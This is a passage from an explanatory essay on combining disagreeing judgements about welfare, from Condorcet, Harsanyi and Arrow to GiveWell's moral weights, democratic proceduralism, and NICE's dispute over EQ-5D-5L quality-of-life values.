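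The theorem is much less helpful with evaluative disagreements. It requires a correct answer, and if there is no truth about whether achievement is part of welfare, a majority cannot be right. Even if there is a truth, nobody can check whether people find it more than half the time. People brought up in the same society also tend to share their moral mistakes. Condorcet published his theorem around the time Bentham was arguing against the punishment of sex between men. A vote among English judges would almost certainly have gone against Bentham, and adding more judges who had read the same law books and listened to the same sermons would not have helped.

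### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the Hungarian-American economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who ranks policies rationally and respects unanimous preferences must rank them by a weighted sum of people's utilities. This way of combining values does not depend on a majority being right.

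"Utility" here, in the technical sense due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is a number that represents a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose Anna's best outcome is a cure for her pain and her worst is no treatment. If she is indifferent between a mild painkiller for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the cure and a 30% chance of no treatment, then the painkiller has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 for no treatment to 1 for the cure.

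Informally, the theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough to represent with utilities of this kind.
2. The overall ranking of policies, which says which is better all things considered, is consistent in the same way.
3. If at least one person prefers a policy and nobody prefers the alternative, the overall ranking puts that policy higher. If everyone is indifferent, the two policies rank equally.

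It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In rough outline, the third condition means that the overall value of a policy can depend only on the utilities it gives to individuals. A coin toss between two policies gives each person an expected utility halfway between their utilities under the two policies. The overall value of the coin toss must also lie halfway between the overall values of the two policies. A formula that always averages in this way has to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

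This result is striking for utilitarians because none of the conditions involves adding utilities. But the theorem allows any positive weights. Suppose the clinic would raise Anna's utility by 0.6 without affecting a boy called Tom, while the water pipes would raise Tom's by 0.4 without affecting Anna. With equal weights, the clinic is better, by 0.6 to 0.4. If Tom's utility has twice the weight of Anna's, the pipes are better, by 0.8 to 0.6. Both rankings satisfy all three conditions.

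We also can't find the weights by studying Anna's and Tom's preferences more closely. Their scales run from 0 to 1 only because we chose to number them that way, and as Jevons saw, multiplying all of Tom's numbers by ten would change none of his choices. To choose the weights, someone has to judge how the gap between Tom's worst and best outcomes compares with the gap between Anna's, which is the interpersonal comparison the council was already arguing about.

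Critics such as Amartya Sen have also doubted that these utilities measure welfare. Anna might rate the painkiller at 0.7 because it relieves most of her pain, or because she hates taking chances. Either way, she makes the same choices between gambles and so has the same utility, but the painkiller may do her much less good in the second case.

### An observer who does not know who he is

Harsanyi's second argument was meant to supply the weights. He imagined an impartial observer choosing between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the society he chose. A rational observer would choose the society with the highest expected utility. Because every position is equally likely, that is the average of everyone's utility, so everyone has the same weight. Unlike Firth's all-knowing ideal observer, Harsanyi's is impartial because he does not know which person to favour.

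*The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) compares this with an earlier version by the economist William Vickrey. Vickrey's observer uses his own tastes to decide which distribution of income he would like to join, given an equal chance of ending up with each income in it. Harsanyi realised that an impartial person should also consider the tastes of the people he might become. If the observer might turn out to be a monk, he has to consider how good a small income is for someone who wants to live as a monk, even if he would hate living that way himself.

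To do this, the observer needs what economists call *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. He might, for example, prefer being Anna without her pain to being Tom with better concentration. Such preferences would solve the problem of interpersonal comparison if everyone had the same ones. But suppose two observers imagine the two lives as carefully as they can and assign these gains:

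| | Being Anna, cured of pain | Being Tom, with clean water | Average gain from the clinic | Average gain from the pipes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Clinic |
| Observer 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 5 | Pipes |

Neither observer knows whether he will be Anna or Tom, so neither is favouring himself. They still disagree, because Observer 1 thinks pain is worse than poor concentration and Observer 2 thinks the opposite. Mongin concludes that Harsanyi must assume all observers have the same extended preferences, and that Harsanyi does not adequately defend this assumption. Without it, each observer has his own utilitarian formula.

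Harsanyi and others argued that people would have the same preferences between lives if the lives were described fully enough. They reasoned that if one person would rather be a monk and another would rather be a merchant, something must have caused the difference, such as their upbringing or their genes. So we should include those causes in the descriptions, and ask both people about being a merchant with a particular upbringing and particular genes. Once the descriptions include every cause, in their view, nothing remains to make the two people's preferences differ. Broome replies that the argument confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. However much we put into the description of the merchant, the person reading it still has her own upbringing, which can affect which life she prefers.

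Mongin also questions whether the observer should think each position equally likely. An observer who knows nothing about who he will be need not conclude that he is as likely to be Anna as Tom. Mongin considers observers who estimate the chances differently, and again each ends up with a different formula. He thinks Harsanyi's reasoning proves something, but does not show that impartiality leads to utilitarianism.

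### Combining the observers

If observers disagree, one could aggregate their comparisons. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine how this might work on the view that welfare consists in getting what one rationally prefers. They begin with a rule proposed by the legal philosopher Matthew Adler, on which one life is at least as good as another for the person living it only if everyone's extended preferences agree that it is. The rule is cautious, but it would leave a great many lives incomparable. For example, Queen Victoria was surely better off than an average Roman slave, but under Adler's rule that claim would be false if even one rational person preferred to be the slave.

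Majority voting gives more answers, but they can contradict each other. Suppose three observers compare the lives of Anna, Tom and a farmer. From best to worst, one ranks them Anna, Tom, farmer; another Tom, farmer, Anna; and the third farmer, Anna, Tom. Two observers think Anna is better off than Tom, two think Tom is better off than the farmer, and two think the farmer is better off than Anna. No ranking of the three lives fits all of these majority verdicts.

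The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimity must either give one person complete control or violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires the rule's ranking of Anna and Tom to depend only on how people rank those two, not on their opinions about the farmer. Greaves and Lederman prove a similar result from weaker assumptions and recommend dropping the independence condition.

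The Borda count is one rule that lets the ranking of two options depend on a third. With three options, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Suppose three of five observers rank the lives, from best to worst, as Anna, Tom, farmer, and the other two rank them Tom, farmer, Anna. Anna gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and Tom gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so Tom counts as better off. Without the farmer, Anna would have beaten Tom by three votes to two. It is odd that whether Anna is better off than Tom should depend on whether a third person is on the list, and someone who wants Anna to come out ahead could leave the farmer off. But the two observers who put the farmer between Tom and Anna seem to think Anna is far behind Tom, and a rule that ignores this throws away information.

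Greaves and Lederman say that other objections to extended preferences, which they discuss elsewhere, are fatal to the whole programme, and they do not claim that a better rule would rescue it.

### When everyone approves for opposite reasons

Mongin and Pivato (2016) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that people in both of Harsanyi's theorems face risk, meaning gambles with known probabilities, so they have no factual disagreement to resolve. The council has to deal with disagreements about both facts and values. An obvious plan is for experts to combine their beliefs about what each project would do and for citizens to combine their values. The government could then multiply the combined probabilities by the combined values.

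A hypothetical scheme gives land to nomadic herders in the hope that they will settle. It succeeds if they settle and fails if they sell the land and go on herding. Two judges want what is best for the herders. Judge A thinks they would be better off settled and will probably settle. Judge B thinks settling would destroy a good way of life, but expects most of them to sell the land and buy animals with the money. If doing nothing has a value of 0, their estimates are as follows.

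| | Probability of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Judge B | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Judge A's expected value for the scheme is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and Judge B's is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so both approve of it. But if the government averages their beliefs and their values separately, the scheme has a value of −2 whether it succeeds or fails, and the government would reject it even though both judges recommend it.

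Another kind of average would not remove the problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under fairly mild further conditions, any method that combines beliefs and values separately will sometimes go against a unanimous preference between actions, unless it gives one member of the group control (*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, 1979). Mongin extended the result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). He showed, roughly, that if the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group that acts on a single set of probabilities and values must either copy one member or violate some of the members' unanimous preferences.

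One response is that the group should not respect this kind of unanimity. Mongin later called it "spurious", because the judges agree about the scheme only by disagreeing about everything relevant to it. Judge A approves only if the chance of success is above five-sixths, and Judge B approves only if it is below one-sixth. No single probability would satisfy both, so at least one judge supports the scheme because of a factual mistake and would oppose it on learning the truth. If a survey of the herders showed that half would settle, both judges would change their minds, and each would put the expected value at −2.

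The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made a similar point in 2004 with the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the duel is a good idea. The economists proposed that a group should have to respect a unanimous preference only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. With that restriction, a group can combine beliefs and values separately without contradiction.

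This is convincing about the duel, where the two men cannot both win. The herders are a harder case, because the scheme would be good if either judge were right about everything. The table shows the scheme's expected value under each combination of the judges' views.

| | If Judge A is right about values | If Judge B is right about values |
|---|---|---|
| If Judge A is right about the probability | +0.4 | −4.4 |
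| If Judge B is right about the probability | −4.4 | +0.4 |

The average of these four numbers is −2, as before, so the government is in effect treating all four combinations as equally likely, including the two in which each judge is right about one thing and wrong about the other. That is reasonable if knowing how herders behave has little to do with knowing what is good for them. But if one judge has lived among herders for twenty years and the other has never met one, the first may well be right on both counts. With these numbers, the scheme deserves support if the chance that one of the two judges is right on both counts is above about 92%, even though we may not know which judge that is.

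The agreement between philosophers and economists about climate policy may be partly of this kind, since they arrived at similar policy paths for different reasons. To find out, a government would have to ask whether both groups would still support the policy if they agreed on the facts.

### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Majorities can also contradict themselves when a verdict depends on several questions. Suppose three judges agree that the government should adopt a new safety regulation if and only if it will save lives and those lives are worth more than its costs.

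| | Will it save lives? | Do the lives outweigh the costs? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 3 thinks saving the lives would be worth the cost but doubts that the regulation would save them. Each judge is consistent, but majorities accept both reasons for the regulation and reject the regulation itself. Lawyers first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that no rule can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all judges alike and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question. Adding judges or changing the size of the majority required therefore would not remove the problem.

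The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and deducing the verdict, which leads it to adopt the regulation, or by voting only on the verdict, which leads it to reject the regulation. A chairman who knows his colleagues' views can therefore determine the outcome by choosing what to put to a vote.

Condorcet's arithmetic gives some grounds for voting on the reasons rather than the verdict. Suppose the regulation would in fact save lives, and those lives do outweigh its costs. Each judge has a 60% chance of being right about each of these two questions, independently of the other question and the other judges. The chance that a judge gets both right, and therefore supports the regulation, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. That is below one half, so in a vote on the verdict, a larger group is more likely to reject the regulation. Three judges would adopt it about 30% of the time,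 and a thousand would almost never adopt it. If three judges vote on the reasons instead, the chance that the majority is right about both is 0.648 × 0.648, or 42%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

Voting on the verdict is more cautious than voting on the reasons. If the regulation would save no lives, and saving them wouldn't have justified the cost, three judges reject it 93% of the time when they vote on the verdict and 88% of the time when they vote on the reasons. A group might reasonably prefer to vote on the verdict if adopting a bad regulation would do much more harm than rejecting a good one.

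The argument for voting on reasons also assumes that judges have a better than even chance of being right about whether the lives outweigh the costs, which is an evaluative question. If they don't, or if that question has no true answer, the group may do better to ask engineers the factual question and settle the value of a life some other way. GiveWell has tried to separate the two questions like this.

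### How GiveWell values a life against an income

GiveWell's researchers use evidence to estimate how many deaths a malaria programme prevents, or how much a cash programme raises incomes. To compare the two, they also need *moral weights*, numbers for how much good each outcome does. One unit is the good done by doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. If preventing a death is worth 100 units, a programme that prevents one death does as much good as one that doubles consumption for 100 very poor people for a year.

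For several years, GiveWell's employees each proposed a set of weights. GiveWell calculated every charity's cost-effectiveness with each set and took the median of the results, so it was combining something close to verdicts from people who shared the same evidence. By early 2019 this method gave a child's life a value of 48 units and an adult's 85. According to GiveWell (2020), the results could swing from year to year as people joined or left, and the staff knew little about the lives of the people the money was meant to help.

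GiveWell paid IDinsight, a global development research organisation, to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued lives much more highly relative to income than GiveWell's staff did, and young children's lives more highly than adults'. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) reports that staff valued a young child's life 47 times as much as a year of doubled consumption, while respondents valued it 230 times as much. GiveWell settled on a ratio of 100 to 1.

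The ordinary average of the staff's figure of 47 and the recipients' figure of 230 is about 139. To get 100 from a weighted average, GiveWell would have to give the recipients' figure a weight of only 29%. But the geometric mean, which multiplies the two figures and takes the square root, is 104 with equal weight on both groups, and this is how people usually average ratios. Suppose the same money could either save a child's life or double 120 people's consumption for a year. The ordinary average favours saving the child and the geometric mean favours raising incomes, although both weight staff and recipients equally.

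The figure of 100 did not distinguish between ages, and GiveWell needed to know how a newborn's death compares with a five-year-old's. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors. It then gave 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to the years of life that a person loses by dying, and 10% to the judgements of one staff member whose views were near the median. The years-of-life measure was partly a substitute for the recipients' answers, which were too erratic by age to use. Recipients seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds, probably because the samples were small. They therefore influenced the age adjustments only through a formula that looked broadly similar to their answers.

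In GiveWell's (2025) published weights, a newborn's life is worth 84 units, a five-year-old's 134 and a forty-year-old's 86, while the life of someone over eighty is worth 12. Preventing a lifetime of disability from clubfoot is worth 30.

The low figure for newborns may be a compromise between people who disagree about why death is bad. If death is bad because of the good years it takes away, a newborn loses the most. Some philosophers think losing a future matters less when one has little psychological connection to it, and a newborn has hardly any. The Happier Lives Institute estimated the value of saving a child under five at 154 units on the first view and 33 on a version of the second. GiveWell's figure lies between the two, as an average would, so supporters of either view will think it wrong. It could still be a reasonable compromise, although it is hard to find a theory on which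 it is true.

Small changes in how outcomes are valued can affect where the money goes. GiveWell gives the example of a life-saving programme that it rates at 10 times as good as cash and an income-raising programme that it rates at 6 times. If it doubled the value of extra consumption, the second programme's score would double to 12. The first would also rise to about 12, because children who survive malaria in better health tend to earn more as adults. The gap would disappear without any new evidence about what either programme does.

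### What GiveWell had to decide for itself

GiveWell could not derive the 60%, 30% and 10% from the surveys. It says it gave donors most of the weight mainly because their answers seemed the most plausible to its researchers, and because donors distinguished between deaths in the first weeks of life and deaths at age one. The researchers were therefore using their own views to decide how much weight to give other people's. This would be difficult to avoid entirely, because weighting the three sources equally would also have been a choice. So would weighting every person equally, which would have let 2,000 recipients far outweigh 70 donors.

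GiveWell also had mixed reasons for consulting donors. It wanted to know what they thought was right and wanted them to understand what they were paying for, and their answers were quick to collect. It acknowledged that the donors were mostly men, were not very diverse, and knew little about the recipients' lives. Donors' wishes are a good reason for a charity evaluator to explain its weights to them, but they are weaker evidence about how much welfare a child in Nigeria loses by dying.

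The recipients have a better claim to know what would help them most. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that an organisation relying only on experts and staff risks drifting away from the values of the people its decisions affect. But when IDinsight ran a new study for GiveWell in Kenya and India in 2025, many recipients rejected the question of how to weigh cash against other benefits. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers. When the choice was between cash and access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to name a number.

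Any rule for combining people's judgements has to handle answers such as "no number is enough". Suppose four people are asked how many units a child's life is worth, and three say 50, 100 and 300 while the fourth says that no number is enough. If the fourth answer counts as infinite, the average is infinite too, and GiveWell should never fund cash transfers while any child remains to be saved. The median is 200, because it uses only the fact that the fourth answer is higher than the others. If the researchers leave the fourth person out, the average is 150 and the median is 100. Using any of these methods involves a judgement about whether that person was stating a moral conviction, trying to look good to the interviewer, or refusing to engage with a question they found distasteful.

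In the earlier survey, many respondents' answers implied that a life was worth more than $10 million. GiveWell was sceptical of these answers, which it thought might be sincere but didn't help in allocating a limited budget. That is fair, since a government that spent $10 million to prevent each death would soon run out of money to prevent the others. Still, GiveWell wanted to learn what recipients valued and then had to decide which of their answers it could use.

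GiveWell wrote in 2020 that it did not think there was an objectively right set of weights. In 2025 it described its approach as a series of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments that did not rest on a clear rationale. It publishes its weights and a tool that lets readers substitute their own, so anyone who disagrees can see how much the disagreement matters.

In 2025, IDinsight tried several ways of getting more consistent answers, including giving people extra time to think and warning them about the difference between hypothetical and real choices. None did better than the original survey. IDinsight suggested that researchers design exercises in which people deliberate and reflect together before stating their priorities.

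## Letting a fair procedure decide

If a council still disagrees about the clinic and the water pipes after deliberating, it can hold a vote. A councillor on the losing side may accept the result because the vote was fair, even if she still thinks the other project would do more good. *Proceduralism* is the view that a verdict has authority because of how people reached it. If proceduralism is right, the council can know whose verdict counts without first finding out who judges welfare best.

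### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result.

Rawls illustrated perfect procedural justice with a cake that several people want to divide equally. One of them cuts it and must take the last slice. He will make the slices equal, because otherwise the others will leave him the smallest. Everyone knows in advance what a fair division is, and the procedure produces it.

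A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this. A court may follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.

In pure procedural justice, the right result is whatever the procedure produces. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Nobody could have said beforehand who ought to win. The players must actually make the bets, since a person can't claim the money just because they might have won it.

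The trial model fits a welfare standard that holds there is a right answer. If the clinic would produce more welfare than the pipes, a council that votes for the pipes has made a mistake, even if the vote was fair. Under the betting model, the council's choice would be correct by definition, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

But the betting model may fit part of the council's problem. If there is no truth about whether achievement is part of welfare, a fair vote could choose between the clinic and the pipes without risk of missing the right answer. The councillors may also disagree about whether there is such a truth. Some would then think that the vote, like a trial, can reach the wrong answer, and others would think it can't.

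### Waldron on majority decision

Waldron's case for majority decision starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need to act together but disagree about what to do. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that majority decision respects them because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that the disagreement is smaller than it is, or that the other side has persuaded them. It also gives each person's opinion the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's.

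Suppose nine councillors, including the mayor, vote five to four to replace the lead pipes rather than build the clinic. If the mayor, who prefers the clinic, had three votes instead of one, the clinic would win six to five, and the five who lost could complain that her judgement counted for more than theirs. If everyone had one vote but a project needed six to go ahead, neither would pass, and the city would keep its lead pipes and have no clinic, which nobody voted for.

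Waldron's argument assumes only that the councillors' sincere judgements deserve equal respect. It does not depend on majorities being right, so it avoids the problem with Condorcet's theorem.

However, majority decision can respect all the voters equally without showing equal concern for everyone the decision affects. The children who drink the water have no vote, and most of the people the pipes would protect are not yet born. Their welfare counts in a majority decision only as far as the voters care about it, whereas a welfare standard would count it fully.

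### Estlund: correct, but not the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks fairness alone cannot explain why a vote has authority. Tossing a coin is also fair, but nobody wants to decide public health policy that way when evidence is available. Waldron can reply that a coin ignores what people think, since it gives the clinic a 50% chance even if eight of the nine councillors oppose it. But if we ask why a procedure should respond to people's opinions, a natural answer is that people who have considered the evidence are more likely than a coin to pick the better project, which is a claim about results.

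In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that, because results matter, the best judges of them should rule. He answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietician may know better than I do what I should eat, which gives me a reason to listen to her but doesn't give her a right to command me. That right needs a further justification, which Estlund holds must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, where "qualified" means roughly "reasonable".

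Estlund thinks claims about who is wise nearly always fail this test. Mill proposed in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that educated people should have extra votes. Estlund grants that education may improve judgement, but educated people may also share a class background or other trait that biases them, and the harm from this bias may outweigh the benefit of their education. A person can reasonably suspect this without being able to say what the bias is.

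Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, combines fairness with accuracy. A democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that all qualified points of view can accept as better than chance at finding good answers, and as better than any other procedure they could all accept. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where the verdict has authority even when the jury is mistaken, because juries hear evidence and argument and so tend to get things right. A conviction decided by coin flip would have no such authority, even if the defendant were guilty.

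That suits a standard with right answers but no infallible way to find them. It can lead to worse decisions, though. Suppose an expert panel would choose the better of two projects 75% of the time and an elected council 60% of the time, but some reasonable people object to the panel. Over a hundred decisions, the council will choose the worse project about fifteen more times than the panel would. Estlund accepts such losses because he thinks no one may rule others without a justification they can accept. A utilitarian who doesn't share that principle will ask why people should suffer from fifteen avoidable mistakes to uphold it.

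The test also depends on who counts as qualified. If the qualified are simply those who agree with the test, any sect could pass it by counting only its own members. Estlund sees this and concludes that one group must really be the right one, whether or not outsiders agree. So his theory also relies on a truth that nobody can certify to everyone's satisfaction, although accepting it requires far less agreement than identifying the moral experts would.

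### Bentham's fear of rulers

Bentham also distrusted wise rulers, but his reasons concerned results. Schofield (2006), in *Utility and Democracy*, argues that "sinister interest" entered Bentham's thought in about 1804 and changed how he understood politics. A sinister interest is one that benefits a person or small group at the expense of the interest everybody shares. According to Turner, in *The Rise of Liberal Utilitarianism*, as Bentham's own projects failed, above all his prison design, he became more convinced that sinister interest was the main obstacle to the general happiness.

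Bentham thought a good official needed three kinds of aptitude: the will to serve the public, the knowledge to do it well, and the energy to act. Examinations can test for knowledge but cannot ensure that an official uses it for other people's benefit. Bentham believed that only elections and public scrutiny could do that.

His point holds even when the ruler is the better judge. Suppose a minister picks the better project 80% of the time when he has no stake in the decision, but only 30% of the time when one of the projects would enrich his friends. A less expert committee with no stake is right 65% of the time. If the minister has a stake in 40% of decisions, he is right in 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60% of them, which is worse than the committee. He does better than the committee only if he has a stake in less than 30% of decisions. He need not be lying, because people readily believe estimates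 that suit them.

Bentham called his main remedy the public opinion tribunal, an imaginary court of everyone who took notice of public affairs, including those with no vote. Its members would collect evidence about how officials behaved, judge them, punish them with a bad reputation, and suggest improvements. Newspapers would do much of this work. The tribunal could not overrule a minister, but it could damage his reputation if he presented his friends' profit as the public good. It needed information to do this, so Bentham wanted governments to conduct their business and keep their accounts in the open.

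The public also needs something it can check. Bentham partly anticipated Rawls's complaint that citizens cannot verify claims about total welfare. As Turner explains, Bentham's constitutional writings set officials four subordinate ends: subsistence, abundance, security and equality. A citizen can see whether people are starving more easily than she can add up their pleasures. But the ends conflict, and Bentham admitted that the right balance between them was not always clear. He said that equality should give way to security, but many people who share his welfare standard would dispute that ranking.

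The public was also a biased court. Bentham never published his argument against punishing sex between men, because he feared how people would react. The tribunal would have upheld the law on that question, even though Bentham was right.

### Mill on being open to correction

Mill hoped that open discussion would correct the public's mistakes. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who silence an opinion assume they are infallible, and that they may be suppressing the truth, or the part of it that the accepted view leaves out. He added that even if the opinion is false, people who never hear their view challenged will forget the reasons for it.

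Turner traces this phrase to Bentham, who used it against constitutions that nobody could amend. A legislature that binds its successors for ever assumes that nobody will ever know better. Bentham wrote that after fifty years of thinking about such matters he would not give his own work "a twelvemonth's immutability".

Mill also considered the reply that governments may suppress an opinion for being harmful, without claiming that it is false. He answered that the usefulness of an opinion "is itself matter of opinion", so a censor would need to be infallible about welfare instead of about truth. This is much the same as the referee problem, and he used it to support free discussion. If nobody can be trusted to make the final judgement about what does the most good, everyone should be able to question other people's judgements.

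Correcting decisions also has drawbacks. Suppose officials decide rightly 70% of the time, and an appeal panel reverses half of their wrong decisions but also a tenth of their right ones. The final decision is right in 0.9 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 78% of cases. But if the officials were already right 90% of the time, the same panel would reduce that to 0.9 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 86%. An appeal also takes time, which the lifeboat crew do not have, and they gain from almost any rule that gets them all rowing in one direction.

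A utilitarian therefore has reason to value procedures because they can correct errors, limit the damage from self-serving estimates, and let people coordinate. None of these reasons depends on respect for voters. The value of the procedures depends on how often the officials are wrong or self-interested, and people may disagree about that too.

### How NICE compares treatments

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures both longer life and better health in a single unit, the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY). One QALY is one year of life in perfect health. A year in worse health counts for less, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

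Suppose a patient would live one year at a quality of life of 0.6 without a new drug and two years at 0.8 with it. The drug gains her 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 QALY. If it costs £24,000 more than her present treatment, the NHS would pay £24,000 per QALY. In April 2026 NICE began using a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the drug would probably pass.

The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, in which patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. NICE uses a *value set* to convert each possible combination of answers into a number. Researchers build the value set from the preferences of a representative sample of the public, so the public, rather than the patients, judges how bad these problems are compared with one another.

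The usual method is the time trade-off. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks, for example, whether a person would rather live ten years in that state or seven years in perfect health. If the person finds the two equally good, the state has a value of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 for them. Some states have values below zero because people consider them worse than being dead.

Mill would have asked people who had lived in both states of health. Most members of the public have to imagine at least one of them, but they pay for the NHS and any of them might need it, which is a reason to ask them. Patients often adapt to an illness and rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. Healthy people may therefore be wrong about the illness, but using the patients' higher ratings would make a cure look less valuable. The choice between the two groups is partly a choice about what welfare is, and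 NICE has made that choice in advance for all its committees.

### The dispute over the five-level values

The original EQ-5D had three levels of severity for each of five problems, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible health states. NICE's values for those states come from interviews in the early 1990s. A newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels and 5⁵ = 3,125 states. In *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) produced a value set for it from interviews with randomly selected members of the English public.

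The government asked a separate group of health economists to check the work. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, reported that the time trade-off tasks covered less than 3% of the possible states. Of the 996 participants, 47% gave inconsistent values to more than a fifth of the states they saw, twice the rate for the older questionnaire. For example, someone might rate severe pain as better than moderate pain with everything else the same. They also found that the statistical model's estimates never stabilised. The team that produced the value set rejected these criticisms in a reply, also titled *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and Feng, 2020), which called many of them misleading or irrelevant and argued that the model suited the data.

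NICE had to choose between two groups of specialists who agreed about what they wanted to measure. NICE's *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* describes how it did this in 2019. NICE and the health department appointed four academics who had worked for neither side, though both sides could suggest names. Each received the same papers and answered the same questions in writing. NICE asked them not to discuss their findings with each other, which made their errors more independent, and Condorcet's jury theorem assumes such independence. The advice was not binding, and NICE expected that the four might disagree.

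All four reports on the new EQ-5D-5L values for England raised concerns about the data and the modelling. In one of them, *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (2019), Fiebig thought the solution would need "some sensible middle ground", but there was no obvious halfway point between using the numbers and refusing them. In an October 2019 update to its *Use of the EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (2017), NICE refused the new values and backed a fresh study.

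That study, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), used 1,200 interviews about 102 health states. An independent team checked the data while the interviews were still going on, and the researchers chose among models by criteria they had fixed beforehand. NICE consulted the public from 15 April to 27 May 2026. It confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt the new values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the pharmaceutical industry's trade body.

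### Who gains from the new numbers

The economists had argued about sampling and statistics, but the new values also change which patients' treatments look worthwhile. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports the results of applying them to 39 past decisions.

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
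| Other conditions, extends life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The new set generally gives higher values to states of imperfect health. Suppose the value of living with a certain illness rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A drug that gives someone an extra year with the illness now gains 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.6, while a drug that cures the illness for a year gains 0.25 instead of 0.4, a fall of 37.5%. Both changes follow if the public thinks life with the illness is better than NICE had assumed.

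That can reverse decisions. With the typical change for its type, a cancer drug's cost per QALY would fall from £38,000 to about £33,400, and a migraine drug's would rise from £24,000 to about £38,100. The cancer drug would move below the £35,000 limit and the migraine drug above it, with no new evidence about what either drug does.

NICE expects less disruption than this suggests. The figure for medicines that do not extend life is based on only 11 results, most with very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset the change. But NICE accepts that people with some disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis and ulcerative colitis, may lose out. The trade body's study of 71 appraisals also found that patients could lose access to some medicines. Drug companies gain when the NHS buys more, so the trade body has an interest in the result, but both analyses found that the same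 treatments do worse.

The interviewers ask people about their own health, and a different question might have favoured those patients. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on patients near the end of life, many people put better quality of life ahead of longer life. (OHE, a health economics institute, had received the funding for the rejected value set.) A person can consistently want more time for herself and still think the NHS should put quality of life first. So even after NICE has decided to consult the public, it has to decide what to ask.

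### Appeals, and four conditions for a fair process

A NICE committee publishes a draft recommendation for comment before it makes a final one. The organisations that took part, such as the manufacturer and patient groups, may then appeal. They can argue that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence. Arguing that the committee struck the wrong balance is not enough. A panel of people who had no part in the decision hears the appeal. If the panel upholds it, it normally sends the matter back to the committee instead of making its own decision about the drug.

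An organisation that is still dissatisfied can go to court. In 2008 the drug company Eisai persuaded the Court of Appeal that NICE had acted unfairly over a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because NICE had given it only a version of the economic model that it could not run. The court required NICE to let its critics check the calculations, but did not decide whether the drug was worth its price.

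The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a test for institutions of this kind, called *accountability for reasonableness*, first with American health insurers in mind. They argued that because fair-minded people disagree about how to ration care, a decision should be legitimate if the process behind it meets four conditions. The decision-makers must publish their reasons. Those reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting people's needs with limited resources. There must be a way to challenge and revise decisions. And someone must enforce the first three conditions.

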